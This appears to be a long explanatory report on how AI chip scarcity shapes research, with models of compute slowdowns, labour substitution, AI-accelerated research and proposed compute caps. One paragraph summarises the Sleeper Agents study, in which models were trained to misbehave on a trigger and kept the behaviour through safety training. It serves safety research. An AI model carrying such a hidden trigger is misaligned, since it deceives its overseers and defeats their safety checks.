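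Before it merged with DeepMind in 2023, Google Brain ran an internal market for chips. Researchers received credits to buy them at a price that moved with demand, and they pooled their credits or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. This let a few enthusiasts try something their managers didn't care about. Google still sets aside some compute for individual researchers, but the amount shrinks whenever the company trains a large model.

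Most of these accounts come from people who left to start their own companies and have investors to impress. Google says it has a rigorous process for balancing customers' needs against long-term research. But Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said that researchers need many chips to try ideas "at a big enough scale", according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. Prominent researchers were not guaranteed compute either. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors. Less than two years later, it cut compute for one of his teams in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI, as Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*.

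Even Nvidia's researchers can't get enough chips. In *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026), Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the company's applied deep learning research, says that his teams complain most about their limits on chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive sometimes tells him the chips he wants "are sold". He says the shortage pushed his team to make its Nemotron models more efficient. But Nemotron also got more support once people at Nvidia decided it mattered to the company's future, and a project without that commercial argument might have lost its chips instead.

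The clearest figures come from Ai2, an American non-profit institute with about 150 researchers and several thousand chips. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* reports that at any moment, its researchers are requesting two to three times as many chips as it has. Researchers used to set the priority of their own jobs, and eventually every running job was marked "high". Some also reserved chips with empty jobs so that they could fix bugs quickly, which wasted chip time. Ai2 now gives each project a budget of chip time, which managers set in advance according to the impact they expect. This should reduce hoarding, but a project whose value is hard to foresee still needs a manager who is willing to give it chip time.

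### What each approach needs

A project may need a huge number of operations, many linked chips at once, or only access to a model that somebody else has trained. Frontier pre-training needs both the operations and the linked chips. The chips have to combine their results at every training step, so one slow connection can hold up the whole cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 193,000 H100s running at a third of full speed would take 90 days to do that much computation.

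Reinforcement learning also uses many operations, but the work is easier to divide among chips. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used some chips to generate attempted solutions and others to update the model from the scored attempts. The updating chips could run up to eight steps ahead, so the two groups did not have to wait for each other at every step.

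"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reports that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as training compute grows, R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ). Here R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, M is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose two methods both start at 20% and have a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and an M of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 60% and an M of 2,500. After 1,000 hours, the first method leads by 35% to 31%. The two draw level at 3,500 hours, and after 16,000 the second leads by 55% to 48%. A group that had only 1,000 hours to test each method and chose the higher score would pick the one that does worse with more compute.

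Khatri and colleagues found similar reversals among commonly used methods. Their curve lets researchers estimate a method's ceiling from the early part of a run, which should help poorer groups. But to get a stable fit, they usually had to leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours on GB200s. Eight H100s, which are slower, would take about 20 days to do that much computation for a single method.

AI research agents need compute both to run and to carry out the experiments they start. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices customers pay, and the figure at the 90th percentile was over $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher generated over 50 times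 as many tokens in June 2026 as in the previous November. A chip supply that grows 3.4-fold a year cannot support that growth for long.

Work on new model designs and optimizers usually starts with small models, but researchers need much more compute to check whether a gain holds in large ones. Post-training can take far less compute if a good model already exists. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model to reason at length with 1,000 worked examples, in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. They took the examples from a Google model, so they depended on two expensive models that other people had trained.

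Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, also depends on finished models, but it can take a lot of compute. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained hundreds of small networks to break the internal activity of Google's open-weight models into recognisable features, using over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Evaluation, which measures what models can do, mostly requires running them on test questions. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tested 30 models and paid about $38,000 in fees to the companies that ran some of them.

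Safety researchers who can train only small models cannot check whether their methods work on large ones. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave badly when a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. A safety method that works on a small model can therefore fail on a large one, and testing for this takes enough chips to retrain a large model. Small models are still useful for finding out which methods are worth testing at that scale.

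Theory needs almost no compute until someone tests a prediction. Symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules, can need nearly as little. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which combines a small language model with a rule-based prover, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in 2024. Its developers used 100,000 ordinary processors for three days to generate the training examples. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues then solved 21 of the same problems on a laptop, with no neural network, by combining two older symbolic techniques (*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, 2024). Larger systems have since far outperformed both.

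Evolutionary search makes random changes to a program or network and keeps the ones that work. It often wastes computation but needs little communication between machines. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues had each processor test its own changes and report only a score. The other processors could reconstruct the changes because they had the starting points of each other's random number generators. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in ten minutes on 1,440. Newer systems also need a trained language model, which proposes the changes.

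Brain simulation depends on large clusters much more than robotics does, because simulated neurons on one chip constantly send signals to neurons on others. Lu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, linked 14,012 GPUs to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons. In robotics, the scarce resource is often data from real machines, which more chips would not provide. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) trained *OpenVLA*, a model that controls robot arms, on 970,000 recorded demonstrations using 64 A100s for two weeks.

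These projects differ greatly in ambition, so the table shows what each approach can require, not its average cost. It uses the same price as the earlier examples, $2 per H100-hour.

| Approach | Project | Compute | Approximate cost | Main need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $830 million | Linked chips |
| Reinforcement learning | Khatri and colleagues, whole study | 400,000 GB200-hours | $2 million | Operations |
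| Model design | Multi-token prediction | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | $642,000 | Operations |
| Research agents | Median OpenAI researcher, 250 days | $600 of inference a day | $150,000 at customer prices | Operations |
| Interpretability | Gemma Scope | 6 × 10²² FLOP | $100,000 | Finished model |
| Evaluation | HELM | 19,500 GPU-hours, plus fees | Under $80,000 | Finished model |
| Robotics | OpenVLA | 21,500 A100-hours | $13,000 | Robot data |
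| Post-training | s1 | 7 H100-hours | $14 | Finished model |
| Evolutionary search | Walking humanoid | 240 core-hours | A few dollars | Many separate processors |
| Symbolic methods | Geometry on a laptop | 5 minutes per problem | Negligible | Expert knowledge |
| Brain simulation | 86 billion neurons | 14,012 GPUs at once | Unknown | Linked chips |

### Fewer chips, smaller clusters or higher rents

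If everyone lost half their chips, the largest training runs would fall only about five months behind the trend, since they have been growing fivefold a year. The worst losses would probably fall on projects that managers consider optional, however little compute they use. Dai's visual reasoning project needed far less compute than Gemini, but he couldn't get it. A robotics or interpretability team inside a language-model company could lose all its chips for a few months, as some Google teams did in 2024, while a team with the same interests and its own small cluster would lose half.

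Research agents would run on scarce chips that could serve paying customers instead. A laboratory might still protect the agents' compute if it thought they were speeding up its next model, but it would then have to cut more from human researchers' experiments.

A limit on cluster size has almost the opposite effect. If nobody could link more than 1,000 H100s but anyone could have any number of separate clusters, a run as large as Grok 4's would take about 48 years, unless its developers found a way to spread it over many clusters. The brain simulation would be impossible in its present form. But the largest single run by Khatri and colleagues, 100,000 GB200-hours, would take ten days on such a cluster, and the multi-token prediction experiments would take two weeks. Nearly everything else in the table would go on as before. The main harm to the approaches that need less compute would come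 later, when nobody could confirm which of their results hold at frontier scale.

Research that a restriction doesn't cover might gain chips. In a small example from August 2026, OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments because of possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Allocations to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. One week at one company is thin evidence, and those researchers already had other work ready to run, but it suggests that labs quickly reassign chips when one use is blocked.

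Higher GPU rental prices hurt researchers outside the large laboratories. If the price of an H100-hour rises from $2 to $3.53, a group with a fixed budget can buy 43% less compute. A university that owns its machines is unaffected, as is a laboratory with a long contract until that contract ends. Repeating OpenVLA's training run would cost about $24,000 instead of $13,000, which matters to a small robotics group. Repeating s1's would still cost only tens of dollars.

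The terms of a contract can do more harm than the hourly price. Some cloud companies now want contracts lasting several years and up to 30% of the money in advance, according to 华尔街见闻. A start-up might be able to afford 1,000 H100s for three months, which would cost $5.1 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour. If the supplier insists on two years at the same rate, the contract would cost $41 million, with $12 million due in advance, and the start-up could no longer afford the experiment.

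### Does scarcity revive neglected ideas?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept trying to build in human knowledge, which helped at first, but that general methods that could use more compute, especially search and learning, eventually won by a wide margin. Some researchers hope that a chip shortage would send people back to ideas that the race for scale pushed aside, and Sutton's essay is the best-known reason for doubt.

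Sutton's argument depends on compute getting cheaper. He wrote that if compute stayed constant, using human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. Suppose a hand-built method can't be improved further, but a general method needs ten times as much compute to match it. If the general method's users increase their compute fivefold a year, they catch up in 17 months. If their budgets stay fixed and they gain only from cheaper hardware, at about 1.3-fold a year, they need almost nine years. So a shortage lasting a year or two wouldn't change which approach wins in the end, but a long one could make it worthwhile to spend a whole research career on hand-built methods.

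The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that progress still depended on human ingenuity. People designed the networks that made image recognition work, including the feature that lets them recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and people labelled the training data. This is a good objection to the idea that compute does everything, but a weaker one to Sutton's practical advice, because the designs that lasted were mostly ones that could use more compute.

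In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks did badly for decades on processors that handled one calculation after another. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did comparable work with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Ideas that don't suit today's AI chips may also do better on different hardware.

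Even a very valuable idea may not get its own hardware, because an idea that performs badly on existing chips has trouble producing the results that would persuade anyone to build better ones. Google designed chips for neural networks only after the networks had succeeded on chips made for video games.

A shortage of AI chips does little to change those odds. It makes the dominant hardware scarce without making alternatives available, and the easiest way to adapt is to use the same hardware more efficiently. Nvidia's team did that with Nemotron, and DeepSeek did it with a familiar type of network. At Google, scarcity seems to have narrowed the range of research because managers kept the projects closest to the main product.

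The neglected ideas that did get a chance in 2026 mostly got it outside the large companies. Anna Goldie, who left DeepMind to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, told Bloomberg that she had found about as much compute outside as Google had offered her to stay, but her company had raised $335 million. Dai, who now looks for researchers who have worked with limited resources, also needed investors. Researchers could pursue these ideas elsewhere because money was plentiful while chips were scarce. In a recession, the number of early-stage venture deals falls by about 30%, so a researcher who lost chips at a large company would have a harder time finding them anywhere else. New hardware would suffer as well, since Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years.

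## How long would a compute slowdown delay AI progress, and could more researchers make up for it?

A compute shortage affects some research projects much more than others, so it is difficult to tell from single projects how much it would slow AI progress overall. If compute grew at half its usual rate, progress might take twice as long, or researchers might find enough better methods to compensate. No laboratory has tried this, so economists have modeled it instead. Their answers depend mostly on how easily researchers' work can replace compute.

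### From compute to longer tasks

METR measures AI progress by timing skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then testing which tasks an AI system can do. A system's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect this trend to compute in three steps.

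They argue that the time horizon Y follows a power law in effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A. Y is therefore proportional to (A × C)^γ. They estimate that γ is 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

New methods, in turn, come from experiments. In the model, A improves at a speed proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is experimental compute. A larger λ means that additional compute brings more discoveries, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The growth rate of A is this speed divided by A, so it is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If λ/β is 1 and experimental compute triples every year, methods also become three times as efficient every year. If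 experimental compute stops growing, methods keep improving, but their growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

Finally, they assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g. The horizon then grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g. Everything in front of g is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. (Halving the growth rate means, for example, going from two doublings a year to one.)

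The second step is the weak point because it leaves out researchers entirely. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because it is simple and plausible, and they acknowledge that it rules out runaway progress driven by AI researchers. Historical data can't confirm the assumption, because compute, staff and spending all grew exponentially along with time horizon, and each correlates with it about equally well.

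### What a slower doubling would mean

Suppose the best AI system can do one-hour tasks, and compute growth halves, so that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, are 7.4 doublings away, so AI would reach them in 8.6 years instead of 4.3. Tasks that take a 40-hour working week are 5.3 doublings away and would be delayed by 3.1 years.

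The delay is shorter if the slowdown starts later. If the old pace lasted two more years, the horizon would reach almost 11 hours before the slowdown began. It would then reach one-month tasks after 6.6 years in total, a delay of 2.3 years.

A one-time loss of compute delays AI progress much less than slower compute growth does. Losing half the chips sets compute back only about five months if it then returns to its old growth rate, and in this model later milestones slip by at most about that long. Slower growth adds to the delay every year it lasts.

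### The test and the forecast

To check the first step, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size and training compute but use almost the same methods, so A stays fixed while C changes. If the power law holds, a graph of horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

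It roughly was, with a single slope accounting for 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The line flattened for the largest models, which may be because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same amount of text instead of giving the larger ones more. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. But they estimated many of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and they ran METR's tasks on the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does. They also acknowledge that two model families are very few.

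The same slope implies that methods became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. This estimate includes post-training, unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3.

The forecast uses OpenAI's plans for compute spending up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. It assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 continues at the pace planned for 2029 to 2030. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then be able to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend would suggest.

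A slowdown delays the 80% milestone more than the 50% milestone because the 80% milestone takes more doublings to reach. A system that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time can complete only shorter tasks 80% of the time. If its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, it needs another 2.3 doublings to reach one hour at 80%. In the earlier example, where the slowdown begins after two years, these extra doublings all fall in the slow period, and the delay grows from 2.3 years to about 3.7.

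The forecast delay is longer if the flattening in the test is real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed returns to compute to decline, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. They call their main forecast illustrative, and it depends heavily on OpenAI's spending plan, which the company has since revised.

### Time horizons since the forecast

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports METR's updated measurements, in which the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, close to the old figure, but every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161). At the faster rate, going from one-hour to one-month tasks would take 2.7 years, and halving the growth of compute would add another 2.7 years.

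Compute doesn't seem to have accelerated enough to explain this. In the forecast's historical data, OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold a year, so by that pattern compute should have grown about sevenfold too. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of about 3.3-fold a year for the world's stock of AI chips. OpenAI's capacity grew at least 3.5-fold a year over 2024 and 2025, judging by its disclosed power supply and Epoch AI's estimate of its chips.

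OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. If its 2024 R&D compute bill and its planned 2026 training budget cover the same costs, spending grew 2.5-fold a year. Because computing also got cheaper, the number of operations that money could buy grew about 3.3-fold a year. None of these figures isolates the compute used for the best models, which may have grown faster. Still, they suggest that something else has been lengthening the horizon since 2023, perhaps better training for reasoning or help from AI itself.

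The slowdown in OpenAI's plans was not due until about 2028, so the main prediction remains untested. Time horizons may also be reaching their limits as a measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They add that people strongly disagree about whether horizons will keep growing exponentially with effective compute or start growing faster than exponentially.

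### Replacing chips with researchers

Researchers can save compute by planning experiments more carefully, choosing better ideas, and learning more from small runs. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace compute in this way. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

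With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula for research output is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is research compute, L is labour, and both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.) Suppose a laboratory loses half its compute and hires ten times as many equally good researchers. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output is (½ × 0.71 + ½ × 3.16)², or 3.7 times the starting level. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ × 2 + ½ × 0.1), or 0.95 times the starting level, so the larger staff would not quite make up for the lost compute.

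The table shows output after compute has halved.

| Researchers | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 times | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 3.74 | 2.24 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 100 times | 28.7 | 7.07 | 0.995 | 0.50 |

With no additional staff, the four columns are fairly close together, so the elasticity has little effect on the immediate loss of output. But it has a large effect on whether hiring can make up for that loss. At σ = 0.5, output never quite returns to 1, no matter how many people are hired.

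Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their forecast, with σ set to 1. They gave labour two-thirds of the weight in research and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because the model still uses compute to train the final systems as well as to run experiments, and because staff grow much more slowly than compute. They also think investors who stopped paying for chips would probably stop paying for new staff.

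### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using figures they collected on headcount, pay, training compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They assumed that companies buy the cheapest mix of compute and labour that can do the work. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should use more compute per researcher, and σ can be estimated from how much more it uses. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a sixfold rise in compute per researcher means σ is about 2.6, and a rise of only 41% means it is 0.5.

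The first version of the analysis estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58. The estimate was high because compute had become far cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories had increased compute per researcher by a much larger factor than the relative price fell. If this estimate is right, labour and compute replace each other easily.

The second version counts experiments instead of operations. Researchers may need a certain number of runs near the current frontier, and a test that was close to the size of the best models in 2018 is tiny today. Whitfill and Wu measured this number as research compute divided by training compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Since experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, the same purchases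 now suggested that companies can't replace experiments with researchers. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional frontier-scale experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how laboratories divide compute between research and training, a ratio of 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so it can't respond much to their price. A low estimate was therefore likely from the start, and they warn that it could be badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year, which would make the ratio about 9 to 1. Using the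 wrong ratio doesn't affect the result if the true one stayed constant, but it may well have changed in ten years.

The first estimate has problems too. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, which would make the two inputs weak complements. The paper calls the results of all its checks qualitatively similar, which slightly understates how different the 0.89 result is. Another reason to doubt the first estimate is that adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed it enormously, when it should have made no difference if the estimate were right.

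In the second version, a compute slowdown could do less harm than the near-zero estimate suggests. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of research compute and its largest training run uses 10, so it can run ten experiments at full size. If both figures halve, it can still run ten, and its researchers can be as productive as before at the smaller scale. The damage is greatest if managers protect the largest training run and take the whole cut from experiments, as they probably would when competing for customers. Shrinking the largest run also loses the gains from methods that help only at large scale.

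Better data would help more than further analysis of these 27 observations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the results. Because that is expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### When the researchers are AI systems

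No company can hire a hundred times as many good researchers, but it may be able to run that many copies of an AI. If AI improves its own methods, the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, who improve the methods further. In the extreme case, which economists call a software intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating even though compute and human staff stay fixed. A compute slowdown would then matter far less. In Whitfill and Wu's model, such an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it would require ideas to get easier to find as methods improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

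Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 how strong this feedback loop would have to be to sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A one-point rise in the score has to increase research effort, which has to improve methods enough to raise the score by at least another point. Using published estimates for the other links, they calculated that this happens if each point makes research at least 15% more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to increase research output by at least 15%.

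They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9% for each point the models improved. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the models had gained 16 points since early 2025, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. They consider the engineers' figure too high, partly because people's work is only one input to research, so the true gain per point was probably below 9%. But it has been rising, because a better model is worth more to researchers once it can do whole tasks for them. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

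Progress could also speed up and then stall. If AI improves only some parts of the training process, the parts it can't improve eventually account for most of the compute. Suppose a training run spends 50 units of compute on each of two processes. Making one ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A second tenfold improvement to the same process cuts the total only to 50.5.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each unit of compute, and finds that an intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Under the paper's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, if AI could do only half of the tasks, even unlimited copies of it would raise research output at most about sixfold. If it could do 90%, the limit would be about 370-fold.

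The share of tasks that AI can automate seems to be growing fast enough for an explosion. The paper estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, so 100 hours of such work would shrink to 40 after one doubling and 16 after two. Efficiency gains are more likely to fall short. Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling an explosion requires, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. Both conditions held in 49% of the paper's simulations, but these only cover the range of published estimates, so 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

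In this second model, compute means only the chips that run AI researchers. The model leaves out experimental compute, so we can't use it to judge whether those researchers would get stuck waiting for experiments. It therefore gives an optimistic picture of what AI labour could do in a compute shortage.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem to have had different experiences in 2026. In October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its newest model, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Google's internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The new model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and greater company investment.

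The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true. Laboratories may need more and more help from AI just to keep up the old pace as ideas get harder to find, and they can release models more often without improving them faster. But the October report is much stronger evidence because it contains measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was remarking on his own company's success in an interview.

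The evidence for a speed-up comes mainly from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) summarises the results. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index, but gained about 29 a year after October 2025. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's overall range was about 1.3 to 3, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

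METR also tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes. It concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the additional speed by October 2026, and thought other factors had probably also contributed in late 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares these findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it.

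Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Progress was 1.9 times its old rate, and they attributed 80% of the increase to AI. This speedup came five months sooner than in the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

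The acceleration at Anthropic looks real, though its size is uncertain. The 80% share is a guess, and the forecast for 2027 also assumes that the speed-up will keep growing. Google's report is a good reason not to assume the same of every leading laboratory. Google was also rationing chips among its researchers, which could have limited how much AI contributed there, but nobody has shown that it did.

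Neither case shows what would happen if compute ran short. Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 as it spent on compute in an average quarter of 2025. Part of the increase went to serving customers and paying higher prices, but the company's AI researchers were clearly not short of compute.

### How much could AI researchers make up?

AI researchers need chips rather than salaries, so a laboratory that loses half its compute has to cut its AI workforce, its experiments or both, unless it diverts chips from serving customers.

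Suppose a laboratory uses 20 units of compute to run AI researchers and 80 for experiments. Its total then falls to 50 units, split in the same proportion, so AI researchers get 10 and experiments get 40. Meanwhile, better methods triple the work AI researchers do per unit of compute. The laboratory now has 1.5 times as much AI labour but half as many experiments. With the equal-weight formula, research output is 0.93 of its old level at σ = 2 and 0.75 at σ = 0.5. The threefold efficiency gain would not fully restore output in either case, although further gains could do so at σ = 2.

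The possible outcomes vary much more in the longer run. The next table applies Whitfill and colleagues' model to the earlier example, in which the time horizon has to grow from one hour to 167. It uses their value of 0.95 for λ/β, which means that better methods contribute almost as much to progress as additional training compute. The last row shows what happens if the AI Futures Project's 1.7-fold speed-up comes entirely from better methods, which would then be improving about 2.5 times as fast as before.

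| What drives new methods | Compute growth unchanged | Compute growth halves | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | Progress keeps slowing |
| Compute and human staff, σ = 1 | 4.3 years | 7.8 years | About 43 years |
| Methods improve at the old rate regardless of compute | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 8.8 years |
| AI makes methods improve 2.5 times as fast regardless of compute | 2.5 years | 2.9 years | 3.5 years |

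If the last row were right, a complete stop in compute growth would delay progress by only one year. But that row assumes that AI researchers would work just as well without additional compute for experiments, which conflicts with the near-zero estimate of σ. The first row assumes instead that neither people nor AI can ever make up for missing experiments, and it fits poorly with how fast horizons have grown since 2023.

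The truth probably lies between these rows and may change during a slowdown. At first, AI researchers could work through ideas that need only small experiments, such as improving software or repeating old tests more carefully. But in METR's trials on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments already made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs by AI agents. That share is likely to rise as agents get cheaper to run, and a shortage of chips for experiments would then slow a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers more than it does now.

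## Could governments slow AI progress by capping compute?

A compute cap would deliberately create a shortage to slow AI down, whereas the shortages described so far came from markets, wars or measures against a rival country. Supporters of a cap mostly fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental work, before anyone knows how to control it.

### What a cap could limit

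A government could limit the operations in one training run, the hardware an organisation owns, the number of chips in a cluster, or the number that factories make.

A limit on the size of training runs would have little effect on experiments. A laboratory could do any number of runs just below the limit, but it couldn't use what it learned in a much larger one. A limit on hardware would affect everything a laboratory does, and managers would probably cut experiments first. The rule would have to count H100-equivalents rather than chips, or owners could get around it by switching to newer chips. A limit on cluster size would work only while developers struggle to train one model across many clusters. A limit on chip production would take longest to have an effect, since existing chips would keep running, and it would make AI more expensive for people who only want to use it.

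The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, but the treaty doesn't limit chip production. People could keep using existing models.

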